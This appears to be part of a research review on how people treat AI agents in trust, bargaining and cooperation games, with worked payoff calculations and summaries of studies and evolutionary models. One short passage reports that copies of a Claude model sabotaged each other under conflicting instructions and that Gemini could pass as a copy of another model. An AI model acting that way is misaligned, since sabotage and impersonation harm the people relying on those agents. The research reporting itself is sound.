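The third study lasted 18 rounds instead of 10, and selectors again avoided labelled bots at first, then came to prefer them. This time the humans' earnings fell. Selectors who could not see labels also came to favour bots, choosing them 50% of the time in the second half and humans 41%. Selectors who saw labels replaced human partners with bots, while those who did not see labels moved towards keeping their points. Selectors with less accurate estimates of what candidates would return were more likely to keep their points. Hiding the bots' identity prevented the early avoidance, but it also led some selectors to refuse all candidates.

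### The cost of never choosing a bot

These results allow an estimate of what a selector would lose by never choosing a bot. Selectors can follow that rule only if candidates are labeled, so the estimate uses the second study's groups with icons, where bots returned 19.2 points on average and humans 12.2. Each selector met two of the ten candidates at random. The chance that both were human was 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, the chance that both were bots was the same, and the chance of one of each was 5/9.

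| Candidates | Chance | Never choose a bot | Choose a bot if there is one | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 2/9 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0 |
| One of each | 5/9 | 12.2 | 19.2 | 7.0 |
| Two bots | 2/9 | 10.0 | 19.2 | 9.2 |
| Average | | 11.7 | 17.6 | 5.9 |

A selector that follows the rule earns 5.9 fewer points a round than it could have, a loss of a third. About two thirds of that loss comes from choosing a human over a bot, and the rest from keeping the 10 points when both candidates are bots. The selector earns only 1.7 points more than one that never deals with anybody, and less than the 15.7 points it would earn by picking a candidate at random.

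A careful selector would lose slightly less than this, because it could keep its points when a human's reply seemed unconvincing. The estimate also assumes that human candidates would behave the same without competition from bots.

The loss from refusing bots depends above all on how generous the bots are. If they had returned 8 points, refusing them all would have been the right policy. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other language models, and all but one, a small model from Mistral, returned more than humans did. But these instructions did not tell the models to make money, and a company that uses bots for profit may well tell them to.

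### Exclusion and worse terms

Selectors in that game could leave a bot out but could not offer it a worse deal, because each candidate decided how much to return. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied a game in which people could do both. They put 2,234 participants into groups of three, and each group divided 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on a proposal and sticking to it for ten seconds, and the third player could join them or be left with nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round but lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds.

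Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI, but all three were people. Players did not know their own labels, so they could not have changed their behaviour to match them. Only 9% said afterwards that they had doubted whether the players labelled as AI were really AI.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. Players labelled AI were less likely to be included in the final agreement, and they earned less when they were included.

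| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

To see how much each difference matters, multiply it by the average of the other row:

- Exclusion accounts for (0.882 − 0.835) × 0.935 ≈ £0.044, or 29% of the gap.
- Worse terms account for (0.996 − 0.873) × 0.859 ≈ £0.106, or 71%.

The two parts add up to £0.150 rather than £0.154 because this calculation weights every round equally instead of every player. The calculation shows where the money went but not what would happen if exclusion stopped, because players who are hard to leave out might also get better terms.

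Players labelled AI received less, starting with the opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each type, they initially offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI made similar offers of 3.2 and 2.6 points. This is unsurprising, since they did not know about their label and had no reason to side with other "AI" players.

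The gap persisted even in agreements that all three players accepted, where a human label was worth about £0.12 a round. Players who joined an agreement late received less than those who joined early, but players labelled AI were no more likely to join last than players labelled human. When they joined at the same stage, players labelled AI still received about half a point less.

Godazgar and colleagues point out that a safeguard can miss this kind of disadvantage if it only tracks who takes part in decisions. They contrast their result with earlier experiments by Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues that used the same bargaining structure. In those experiments, women earned less than men, mostly because other players excluded them.

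The gap also depended on how many players had each label. It was £0.223 a round in groups with one player labelled AI and two labelled human, and £0.117 in groups with two labelled AI. Exclusion accounted for 32% of the gap in groups with one AI-labelled player and 18% in groups with two.

Players who favoured humans over "AI" players did not clearly gain or lose points by doing so. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each type made 63% of their two-player deals with the human. Among all players facing one opponent of each type, those who made a two-player deal kept 5.4 points with an AI partner and 5.3 with a human, a difference small enough to be chance.

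The AI label made no difference in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game, probably because players could not single out the supposed AI. In the bargaining game, every proposal gave each player a separate share, so players could treat it differently.

### When the AI represents a person

Godazgar and colleagues told about half of the groups that the AI players were independent agents, and told the others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. If people treat machines worse because no human receives what the machine earns, the second description should have reduced the gap.

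Describing the AI as a delegate rather than as independent made no clear difference to the gap, which was £0.148 for the delegate and £0.160 for the independent AI. The researchers narrowly failed to rule out an effect larger than £0.071 in either direction (*p* = 0.051). Describing the AI as a delegate may therefore help or hurt somewhat, but there is little evidence of the benefit they had predicted. Fu and colleagues similarly found that a possible human beneficiary did not significantly raise opening offers to an AI.

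This could cost people who use AI agents to negotiate money. Players described as AI delegates earned £0.730 a round, compared with £0.878 for players labelled human in the same groups. If real agents faced the same treatment, they would have to raise their earnings by about 20% to match players labelled human. The experiment cannot show whether they would, since people made all the decisions.

### Why avoidance faded in one study and not the other

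Selectors who could see labels came to prefer bots within ten rounds, while players labelled AI in the bargaining game earned less throughout. The results differ partly because the bots in the selection game were more generous than the people, so selectors who paid attention had a reason to change their minds. In the bargaining game, people played under both labels, so there was no advantage to dealing with AI for players to discover.

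That explains why players did not come to prefer the AI label, but not why the gap did not close. If people made low offers because they misjudged how AI bargains, they could have learned otherwise over ten rounds with the same opponents. Godazgar and colleagues do not determine whether the low offers reflected expectations about AI or a belief that it deserved less.

Part of the answer may be who loses from a mistake. A selector who passed over a bot for a human gave up about 7 points, whereas most of the loss from a low offer to an "AI" opponent fell on someone else. The low offers may also have seemed to confirm the belief behind them, that AI settles for less. A player who was left out got nothing, so a player labelled AI had good reason to accept a poor offer. Both explanations are conjecture, as neither study tested them.

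It is also possible that people in both studies had the same lasting reluctance to deal with machines. Suppose selectors treated every bot as if it would return 3 points fewer than they expected. In the first two rounds they expected only 1.6 points more from bots than from humans, so they would have preferred humans. Once they expected at least 3 points more from bots, they would have switched. In the bargaining game, nothing would have outweighed the reluctance. This too is conjecture, but if it is right, the selectors learned that bots were profitable without losing their bias.

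The gap in the bargaining game may not be permanent either. It shrank by an average of £0.004 a round, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of £0.012 to a rise of £0.004. Between the first and tenth rounds, it could have narrowed by as much as £0.11 or widened by almost £0.04. The gap was smaller in the second half of the rounds in groups with two "AI" players, but slightly larger in groups with one.

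The selection game, however, probably made learning easier than a real market would. Selectors saw what both candidates would have returned, so even those who always chose humans could learn that bots were more generous. A camera buyer that refuses a machine seller does not find out whether the camera would have arrived.

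## What selective interaction does to cooperation in a population

An agent that refuses a counterpart or makes it a worse offer changes what the counterpart earns. If people copy behaviour that earns more, the way agents treat humans can change how humans treat each other. Nearly everything known about this comes from mathematical models and simulations, where the "humans" are simulated players that copy one another by a simple rule.

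### How behaviour spreads by imitation

Players in these models don't work out the best strategy. From time to time a player compares its payoff with somebody else's and may copy that player's strategy. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, use a common formula for the chance that player A copies player B:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(B's payoff − A's payoff)))

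The number *β* is the *intensity of selection*, which measures how much payoffs matter when players decide whether to copy.

| Intensity of selection (*β*) | Chance of copying if B earns 1 more | Chance of copying if B earns 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

Under weak selection (*β* near 0), players copy almost at random. Under strong selection, they copy only those who do better.

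Suppose 100 players each play the donation game with all the others, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and *k* of them cooperate. A cooperator receives help from *k* − 1 players and helps all 99 others, so it earns 3(*k* − 1) − 99. A defector earns 3*k*. The defector therefore earns 102 more, or about 1.03 more per encounter, however many players cooperate. As a result, players tend to copy defectors until nobody cooperates.

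Cooperation can spread through its payoffs only if cooperators receive help that defectors do not. Selective interaction can create this difference if agents select on something correlated with cooperation.

### Helping those who carry the same marker

Even a marker that means nothing at first can come to signal cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulates 100 agents, each with a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent gives up 0.1 points to give another agent 1 point if their tags differ by no more than the giver's tolerance. Each agent gets three chances to give per generation and remembers nothing about the agents it meets. Agents that score well leave more offspring, which inherit both tag and tolerance.

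Over 30,000 generations, agents gave in 73.6% of encounters. At the start, intolerant agents do best, because they receive from tolerant agents but give to few. In one typical run, their spread had reduced giving to 43% by generation 70. But some intolerant agents happen to have similar tags, so they help each other and multiply. Soon 75% to 80% of the population have nearly the same tag. An agent that meets another with its own tag is then probably meeting a relative, which will be just as willing to give.

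This outcome occurs only when agents have enough chances to give and the cost of giving is low enough. Agents gave only 4.3% of the time when they had two chances instead of three, and 2.2% of the time when they had three chances but the cost was 0.6.

Cooperation also collapses from time to time. A mutant may receive help because the dominant group tolerates its tag, but have such a low tolerance itself that it gives to almost nobody. Its offspring take over and giving falls. Giving recovers because the offspring share a tag and help one another.

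However, these agents have to help others with identical tags because tolerance cannot fall below zero, so no agent can carry a tag while refusing everybody. Suppose players in the donation game can do the equivalent with a badge. If 40 of 100 players wear the badge and help only other wearers, each wearer earns 39 × 2 = 78 and everyone else earns nothing. A player who now puts on the badge but helps nobody earns 40 × 3 = 120. Others copy this player, and the badge no longer shows that its wearer will cooperate.

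Markers can seem more robust when agents live near their relatives. In a model by Hammond and Axelrod, agents that favour their own group do well against agents that help everybody. *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism* argues that this result has little to do with groups. Agents in the model interact only with immediate neighbours, most of which are clones, so the marker is a rough way to recognise a clone. Agents with a more accurate way to recognise kin outcompete those that rely on the marker.

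Being a machine is a poor marker of cooperation by this standard, because it doesn't distinguish a program that delivers the camera from one that takes the buyer's money and sends nothing.

### Cooperation among copies

A marker is hard to fake if carrying it requires behaving as its other carriers do. Source code can be such a marker. Suppose two players each submit a program to play the donation game for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A program could cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 2. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*. An impostor cannot copy the code and then defect, because changing the program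 to defect would make its code different.

However, the rule is so strict that two programs will defect against each other if they differ only in the name of one variable. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, which its owner may want to keep private. And a counterpart needs a way to check that the code it reads is the code that is running.

An agent could instead cooperate with counterparts that are only similar to it. Let *s* be the chance that the counterpart makes the same choice as the agent. If the agent cooperates, it expects 3*s* − 1. If it defects, the counterpart cooperates only when it chooses differently, so the agent expects 3(1 − *s*). Cooperating is better when *s* is above two thirds, or in general above (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*).

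Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Opponents point out that when the two choose separately, the agent's choice has no effect on its counterpart's, so defecting still gives the agent a better result. Supporters point out that agents that reason this way do better against their own copies than other agents do against theirs. The dispute doesn't arise for programs that read each other's code, because the choice of program affects what the other program does.

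Existing AI agents are some way from meeting these conditions. Gemini could pass as a copy of Opus after asking a real copy one question. Agents that share a model also do not necessarily share a strategy, since copies of the same Claude model sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment when they had conflicting instructions.

### Agents that help only cooperators

AI agents can also reward cooperation among people who have no marker in common. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma through Discriminatory and Samaritan AIs* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) models a population of humans who copy one another and AI agents that never change their rule. "Samaritan" agents help everyone. "Discriminatory" agents help only people who cooperate, so despite their name they select by conduct, not type. The model assumes that discriminatory agents know what each person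 is about to do, which in practice they would have to infer from something like a reputation.

Let there be *N* humans, of whom *k* cooperate, and *M* Discriminatory agents. Everyone meets everyone else once in the donation game.

1. A human cooperator receives *b* from *k* − 1 other humans and from all *M* agents. It pays *c* to *N* − 1 humans and *M* agents. Its total is (*k* − 1)*b* − (*N* − 1)*c* + *M*(*b* − *c*).
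2. A human defector receives *b* from *k* humans and nothing from the agents. Its total is *kb*.
3. The cooperator's total minus the defector's is *M*(*b* − *c*) − (*N* − 1)*c* − *b*.

Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors when

*M*(*b* − *c*) > (*N* − 1)*c* + *b*

With 100 humans, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, this condition becomes 2*M* > 102, so it takes 52 agents, about a third of the whole population. The condition doesn't depend on the number of human cooperators, so 52 agents are enough even if almost no humans cooperate yet.

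The condition includes the final *b* because imitators compare themselves with each other. A defector receives help from the cooperator it is compared with, but the cooperator cannot help itself. Someone who calculated only their own gain from switching to cooperation would leave out this term, and 50 agents would be enough to persuade them to switch.

The agents' effect depends on the intensity of selection. If people only rarely switch strategy at random, the population spends nearly all its time with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The table shows the share of that time in which everyone cooperates, calculated from the model's formulas.

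| Discriminatory agents | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 21% | Under 0.01% |
| 51 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52 | 53% | 79% | Over 99.99% |

When selection is strong, adding two more agents turns a population that almost never cooperates into one that almost always does. Adding them has little effect when selection is weak, because people then give little weight to the extra earnings.

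### Agents that set an example

Samaritan agents give defectors as much as they give cooperators, but cooperators also lose *c* by helping each Samaritan, so each additional Samaritan increases the defectors' advantage. These agents can increase cooperation only if people copy them.

Suppose there are 10 Samaritans and 100 humans. When a defector looks for someone to copy, it can find *k* + 10 cooperators, while a cooperator can find only 100 − *k* defectors. Defectors earn about 1.03 more per encounter, so the chance that a cooperator copies a defector it looks at is *e*^(1.03*β*) times the chance of the reverse. Switches in the two directions balance when

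(*k* + 10)/*k* = *e*^(1.03*β*)

This happens when about 92 of the 100 humans cooperate at *β* = 0.1, about 6 at *β* = 1, and practically none at *β* = 10. Zimmaro and colleagues likewise found that Samaritans produce more cooperation under weak selection, while Discriminatory agents do better only under strong selection. Defectors only ever see a Discriminatory agent defect, so it can't set them an example of cooperation.

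Zimmaro and colleagues also found that when people can tell humans from machines, cooperation increases if they ignore how much the machines earn. A Samaritan earns less than a defector, so people are less likely to copy it. If they ignore its earnings, they copy it half of the times they consider it. In the example with 10 Samaritans, this would raise the number of human cooperators from about 6 to about 11 at *β* = 1, and from none to about 5 at *β* = 10.

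Song and colleagues compared generous AI agents with demanding ones in the ultimatum game. They simulated two groups of 100 humans. Proposers offered either 10% or 50% of a sum, and receivers either accepted any offer or insisted on 50%. Under weak selection, a single AI proposer that always offered half made the human proposers fair, but only some of the human receivers became demanding. A single AI receiver that always insisted on half made both groups fair.

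The demanding agent is so effective because, once every proposer offers half, demanding and lenient receivers earn the same. Human receivers then drift between the two strategies at random, and one agent that never changes its strategy is enough to bias the drift. The strategy of one demanding human has about a 19% chance of eventually taking over a group of lenient receivers, compared with about 0.2% for the strategy of one lenient human in a demanding group.

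Under strong selection, AI proposers that always offer half have no effect, and only agents that demand more of their counterparts bring about fairness. Song and colleagues got better results with proposers that offer half only to receivers who would reject a lower offer. Those agents make it profitable to insist on fairness, much as Discriminatory agents make it profitable to cooperate.

### Agents that select by type

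Zimmaro and colleagues' agents do not choose whom to help based on whether the counterpart is human or machine, but the same arithmetic can be extended to agents that do. The table shows what one agent adds to a person's earnings when the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1.

| How the agent treats humans | Human cooperator gets | Human defector gets | Change in the cooperator's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
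| Helps only cooperators | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Helps all humans | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Refuses all humans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects against all humans | −1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent that helps every human gives people no reason to cooperate with it or with each other, and an agent that refuses every human adds nothing to the payoff difference between human cooperators and defectors. Human defectors still earn more than human cooperators, however many of either kind of agent join the population. Defecting against all humans is worse for cooperation than refusing them all, because a cooperator loses payoff by helping a defecting agent.

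Agents that refuse to cooperate with humans can still do well. If 52 of them help only each other, each earns 51 × 2 = 102, while the humans they refuse end up defecting and earning nothing.

Humans can also refuse to deal with machines, which could reduce cooperation between humans. Suppose the agents help only cooperators, but human cooperators refuse to deal with half of the agents. Each person then collects only half of the reward, so it takes 103 agents instead of 52 to make cooperation worthwhile.

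### When people meet only their neighbours

Refusing all humans has no effect in that calculation partly because everybody meets everybody. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) studied networks where people deal only with their neighbours and copy only human neighbours. They placed agents in the network at random. Some were "neutral", meaning they neither raised nor lowered their neighbours' payoffs. An agent that refuses all humans has the same effect on a human neighbour as a neutral one.

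In a large network where everyone has *k* neighbours, selection favours cooperation without any agents if *b*/*c* is greater than *k*. Cooperators then gain enough from having other cooperators nearby to make up for what they lose to defectors. If neutral agents occupy a share *p* of the places, the condition can be written as

*b*/*c* > *k*(1 − *p*) + *p*

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and four neighbours, cooperation fails without agents because the benefit-to-cost ratio is less than the number of neighbours. It succeeds once neutral agents fill more than a third of the places, because they take up places next to people and so reduce contact between cooperators and defectors. Agents that help cooperators and defect against defectors need to fill only a ninth of the places. If people refused to deal with those agents, the agents would in effect be neutral, and the share needed would rise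 to a third.

In simulations where the benefit of cooperating was 3.5 times the cost, people cooperated most when agents filled 40% to 50% of the places. With more agents than that, people cooperated less, because the agents separated cooperators from each other and left defectors with fewer cooperators to copy.

These thresholds mark where cooperation becomes more common than defection, but they don't measure how common it becomes. Fu, Chen and Christakis derived them for very weak selection, and their main simulations used *β* = 0.002, so payoffs only slightly influenced whom people copied.

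Generous agents can reduce cooperation on a network when selection is strong. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, simulated 100,000 players on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Up to half were bots with a strong tendency to cooperate. Under weak selection, the bots increased cooperation among the other players. Under strong selection, they destroyed it even where the benefit was more than about nine times the cost, high enough for cooperation to survive without bots. Defectors did well next to bots that kept helping them, so neighbouring players copied the defectors. In games where the benefit was too low for cooperation to survive without bots, cooperation never rose above 10%, even when bots filled half the grid.

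Si and colleagues found an exception when each player chose its moves at random, with a fixed probability of cooperating. A bot that cooperates 90% of the time can earn more than the defectors around it in a round when it defects. Its neighbours then copy its strategy of cooperating 90% of the time. For this to work with people, they would have to see a bot profit from defecting and respond by adopting its general habit of cooperating, when they would more likely copy the defection.

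Language-model agents may not respond to networks as the simulated humans do. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* adapted an earlier experiment in which players arranged in a ring dealt with the same neighbours every round. The network did not sustain cooperation among the language-model agents.

### Agents that mimic the player

Helping cooperators while refusing defectors is harder in a public goods game, because everyone in the group gets an equal share of the pool. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) tested three rules for agents in simulated groups of five. Each member could contribute 1 to the pool, which was then multiplied by *r*. A contributor gets back *r*/5 of its own contribution, so a selfish player contributes only if *r* is at least 5.

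When agents were required to always contribute, total contributions rose, but the human players were no more willing to contribute. They earned more from the agents' contributions whether or not they contributed themselves. When each player could decide how often nearby agents contributed, players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money. Only agents that mimicked the player lowered the multiplier at which players began to contribute.

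The effect of mimicry follows from what a contribution brings back. Suppose a player has *k* fellow group members and a share *ρ* of them mimic it. If the player contributes 1, the mimics contribute another *ρk*, and the player's share of all this is *r*(1 + *ρk*)/(*k* + 1). Contributing costs 1, so it pays when

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(*ρk* + 1)

| Share of the other four members that mimic the player | Multiplier at which contributing pays |
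|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

The simulations matched this formula. If everyone else is a mimic, individual and group interests no longer conflict, because a player who contributes nothing receives nothing.

The model overstates how powerful mimicry would be in most real groups. Only one "central" player scores in each game, and every agent in the group mimics that player. In a group of three humans and two agents, the agents can't mimic all three humans at once. Suppose each agent copies one human chosen at random. A person who contributes then brings in, on average, two thirds of an extra contribution instead of two, and the multiplier needed rises from 1.67 to 5/(1 + 2/3) = 3.

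A single mimic may not be enough to make a selfish player contribute, even if it copies only that player. In a group of four with one perfect mimic, a selfish player would contribute only if the multiplier were at least 4/(1 + 1) = 2. Mutzner and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.5 in their groups of three people and a bot. Their conditional bot gave an even weaker incentive than a perfect mimic because it matched the whole group's previous average.

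The Brighter Side's *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* covers the version of Hintze and Adami's work published in *npj Complexity* in 2026. It reports their warning that the results do not carry over directly to real settings. For example, their mimics observe and copy the player without error.

### The assumptions behind these results

Perfect knowledge of what people will do matters just as much for agents that help only cooperators. Suppose such an agent judges each person correctly with probability *a*, and defects against anyone it takes for a defector. It helps a cooperator with probability *a* and a defector with probability 1 − *a*, so it improves the cooperator's relative position by

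3*a* − 1 − 3(1 − *a*) = 6*a* − 4

An agent that always judges correctly adds 2, as before. One that is right 80% of the time adds only 0.8, so it takes 128 agents instead of 52 to make cooperation worthwhile. Agents that are right two thirds of the time have no effect, and less accurate ones favour defectors. The threshold is the same for similar agents that try to cooperate with each other, because in both cases the counterpart has to match the player's choice often enough to make up for what the player gives up by cooperating.

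The models also leave out why anyone would supply the agents. In a population of 100 human defectors, each Samaritan loses 100 and gets nothing back from the humans, so a for-profit company has no reason to run one. An agent that helps only cooperators loses nothing to defectors and gains 2 from every cooperator, so a company could run it for its own benefit.

The models' least certain assumption is about how people choose. Strategies in these models spread according to what they earn, so the intensity of selection has a large effect, but nobody has measured its value for people who deal with AI agents. Expectations and norms also influence people's choices. In the single prisoner's dilemma at the end of the experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, nearly half of participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated too. Only about 10% to 20% expected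 cooperation and defected, although defecting would have earned more. People like these may need fewer rewards from machines to cooperate than the models suggest, but such rewards may also be less likely to change their behaviour.

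## What selective interaction does to reputation

An agent that helps only cooperators has to know who cooperates. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can learn this first-hand, but in a large population most counterparts are strangers, so an agent has to rely on what others say about them. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) defines *indirect reciprocity* as helping someone because this makes it more likely that somebody else will help you later. Indirect reciprocity works only if observers agree on which acts deserve a good reputation. When an agent refuses to help a counterpart because it is a machine, everyone who hears of the refusal has to decide whether to think worse of the agent, and they may not agree.

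### Three rules for judging others

Most models use the one-sided donation game, where refusing and defecting are the same act. After each choice, observers call the donor good or bad. Under the three best-known rules, a donor who helps a good recipient becomes good and one who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. The rules differ only in the reputation a donor gets for helping or refusing a bad recipient.

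| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |

Under image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998, a donor's reputation depends only on whether it helps, so refusing a known cheat does as much damage as refusing an honest player. Under standing, a donor can refuse a cheat and keep its good reputation. Under stern judging, it must refuse, because helping a cheat earns a bad reputation. Both standing and stern judging are among the "leading eight", the rules Ohtsuki and Iwasa found in 2004 when they searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable.

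The cooperation rates come from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 100 players in a game where the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. All players shared the same opinion of each player. When opinions were private, a rule close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still produced a moderate amount. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses that recipient, so one disagreement leads to others.

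### Does refusing a machine count?

All three rules condemn refusing a good recipient, so refusing a well-behaved machine damages an agent's reputation only if observers count the machine as a recipient. Under a *type-blind* rule, observers judge conduct towards machines and humans alike, while under a *human-only* rule they ignore what an agent does to machines.

Suppose a population has 700 humans and 300 machines, all with good reputations. In each round, every agent picks another at random and can give up 1 point to give it 3. Machines help any agent with a good reputation, while humans help humans with good reputations but refuse every machine. An agent's reputation depends on its most recent act that counts toward it.

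1. In the first round, about 490 humans draw another human and help. The other 210 draw a machine and refuse. All 300 machines help.
2. Under the human-only rule, everyone is still good. Under the type-blind rule, the 210 humans who refused a machine are now bad.
3. In the second round, each agent is on average drawn once. A good human therefore expects help worth 3, and the 210 bad humans get nothing from anybody. Machines get help only from other machines, worth 0.9 on average, whichever rule observers use.

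Under the type-blind rule, then, the people who lose help are those who refused a machine. Under the human-only rule only the machines lose.

Later rounds depend on how observers judge agents that refuse the 210. Under standing and stern judging, these refusals don't harm an agent's reputation, so about 30% of humans are bad after every round, though not always the same ones. Under image scoring, the refusals do harm it, and the share of good humans falls by 30% a round, to below 3% after ten rounds. The machines also lose their good reputations, although they refuse only agents with bad ones.

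Under standing or stern judging, average payoffs settle at the values below. The second row is for a single human who starts helping good machines while the other humans keep refusing them.

| | Type-blind rule | Human-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human who refuses machines | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Human who also helps good machines | 2.21 | 2.00 |
| Machine | 0.11 | −0.10 |

Under either rule, a person saves 1 each time they refuse a machine. Under the type-blind rule they then lose 3 in the next round, but under the human-only rule they lose nothing, so they gain by refusing. The machines lose slightly by taking part, and if they are delegates, their owners bear that loss.

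Machine owners might not accept the human-only rule for long. If they told their machines to help only other machines, each machine would earn 0.6 a round, and each human's earnings would fall from 2.30 to 1.40. If nobody refused to help, everyone would earn 2. The human-only rule therefore benefits humans only while machines keep helping people who give them nothing.

There is some reason to expect people to adopt a rule of this kind. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes a theory by Yamagishi and colleagues in which people maintain a good reputation mainly within their own group because they expect help from its members. A split can also arise unintentionally. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) modelled two groups whose members agree with each other about everyone's reputation but may disagree with the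 other group. Players ended up helping their own group more, even though no strategy in the model depended on group membership. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* reaches the same conclusion.

If people swap opinions with each other while AI agents consult a shared database, the same thing could happen between humans and machines. But these are models of human groups, and nobody seems to have tested the prediction on a mixed population.

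### What people think of those who refuse machines

Real observers seem to fall between the two rules. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, ran five studies with 7,917 people. In the main one, a *helper* could split some money equally with a *beneficiary* who had none, or keep it all. A *punisher* could then give up a quarter of their own money to take away half the money of a helper who had kept it all. A *trustor*, who had seen what the helper or the punisher did, then chose how much money to send that player in a trust game. The table compares human helpers who had a human beneficiary with those who had a bot beneficiary.

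| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Share of money sent to a helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of money sent to a helper who did not share | 14% | 27% |
| Extra trust a punisher earned by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

People who gave a bot nothing lost observers' trust, but less of it than people who gave a human nothing. Sharing with a bot earned about as much trust as sharing with a human (the 5-point difference could be chance), so the difference comes mostly from observers being more lenient toward people who refuse a bot.

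Sharing with a human instead of keeping the money raised trust by 54 points, and sharing with a bot raised it by 36, two thirds as much. In the worked example, an agent gains by refusing machines only if this damages its reputation less than a third as much as refusing humans does, because receiving help is worth three times what the helper gives up. If the two-thirds figure applied there, refusing machines would leave the agent worse off. The comparison is rough, since trustors were investing money, not giving help.

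Enforcement may be the weak point. Punishing somebody who slighted a bot costs as much as punishing somebody who slighted a human, but it earns the punisher only a quarter of the trust. Fewer people are willing to punish as a result, so refusing bots is safer.

Makovi and colleagues suspected that people are unsure what others think people owe a bot. Participants did underestimate how many others believed that helpers should share. In one study, when the researchers told trustors that most people held this belief, the extra trust that people earned by sharing with bots rose from 37 to 46 points. In another, when they told trustors that 93% of people held it, the extra trust that bots earned by sharing with humans rose from 44 to 55 points. Each effect appeared in only one study, so the evidence that publicising a norm helps is encouraging but uneven.

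A helper who keeps the money comes closer to refusing the bot than to cheating it, since the bot had nothing to lose. Evidence on active mistreatment comes mostly from robots with bodies:

- Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a robot. How humanlike the robot looked determined whether viewers gave it moral consideration.
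- In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people discussing a less lifelike robot argued about property and sentience. With more lifelike robots, they talked about what the abuse revealed about the abuser's character.
- In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of being rude even to a rude robot, and one explained that bystanders would conclude that the person was not nice.

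People who mistreat machines can lose standing for reasons that have little to do with the machine's interests. But a shopping agent has no body, and other people usually don't see someone cheat it. No published experiment seems to have compared how refusing to cooperate with a machine and cheating one affect a person's reputation.

### Machines that earn and judge reputations

A machine can earn its own reputation, at least with children. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) had 116 children aged 8 to 10 watch a robot play a game with another child and then play with it themselves. Of the children who saw the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who saw it keep its bricks. In this game a player risks three bricks to end up with five, so a robot gains by cooperating if at least 60% of children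 cooperate in return. In simulations using the children's rates of cooperation, two of three simple learning algorithms learned to cooperate. The third did so only when the reward for cooperating was larger.

AI agents may also do some of the judging. Pires and colleagues gave 21 language models 43,200 prompts in which one person helped another or declined to, and asked whether the first person deserved a good reputation. Nearly all the models condemned refusing a good recipient, but they disagreed about how to judge behavior toward bad recipients. Most fell between image scoring and standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. The characters were all people, so the results do not show whether a model would give somebody a worse reputation for refusing a machine. They suggest that agents running on different models could disagree about the same person, and stern judging fails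 when judges disagree in this way.

Models that can judge reputations don't necessarily use them well when they have something to lose. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. They then added arrangements that in theory allow selfish players to cooperate. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

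| Arrangement | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New co-players each round, whose recent moves are visible | 32% |
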